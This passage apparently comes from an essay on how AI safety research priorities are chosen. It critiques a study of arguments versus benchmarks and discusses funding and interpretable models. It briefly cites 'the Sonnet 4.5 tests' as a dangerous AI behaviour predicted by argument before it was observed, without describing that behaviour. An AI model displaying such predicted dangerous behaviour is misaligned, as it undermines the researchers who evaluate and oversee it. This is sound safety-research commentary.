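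Choosing research topics by argument avoids some of the problems of choosing them by score, but it has its own. Ren and colleagues collected plausible arguments for and against several areas of safety research and found them a poor guide to which benchmarks measure general capability. They conclude that abstract reasoning about alignment has been a counterproductive way to direct the field. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that such reasoning is bad at predicting which benchmarks correlate with general capability. The data don't test whether it is also bad at predicting dangers, and the Sonnet 4.5 tests are one example of a problem that people predicted by argument before anyone observed it.

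Language models also had no interpretable alternative, whereas the pneumonia researchers could fall back on logistic regression. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved long ago. The argument is good for images and text, though poor for loan applications.

The neglect of interpretable models in safety research may be a sensible response to the evidence. The DeepMind team sees some progress on these models but no sign that they will become efficient enough for frontier systems, and the inefficiency of weight-sparse transformers supports that view. However, the evidence comes from very few attempts. Coefficient Giving accepts that small readable models could teach researchers something about large opaque ones, but it discourages most people from applying for funding to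 build them. This means it will be slow to find out if it is wrong about how tractable the work is.
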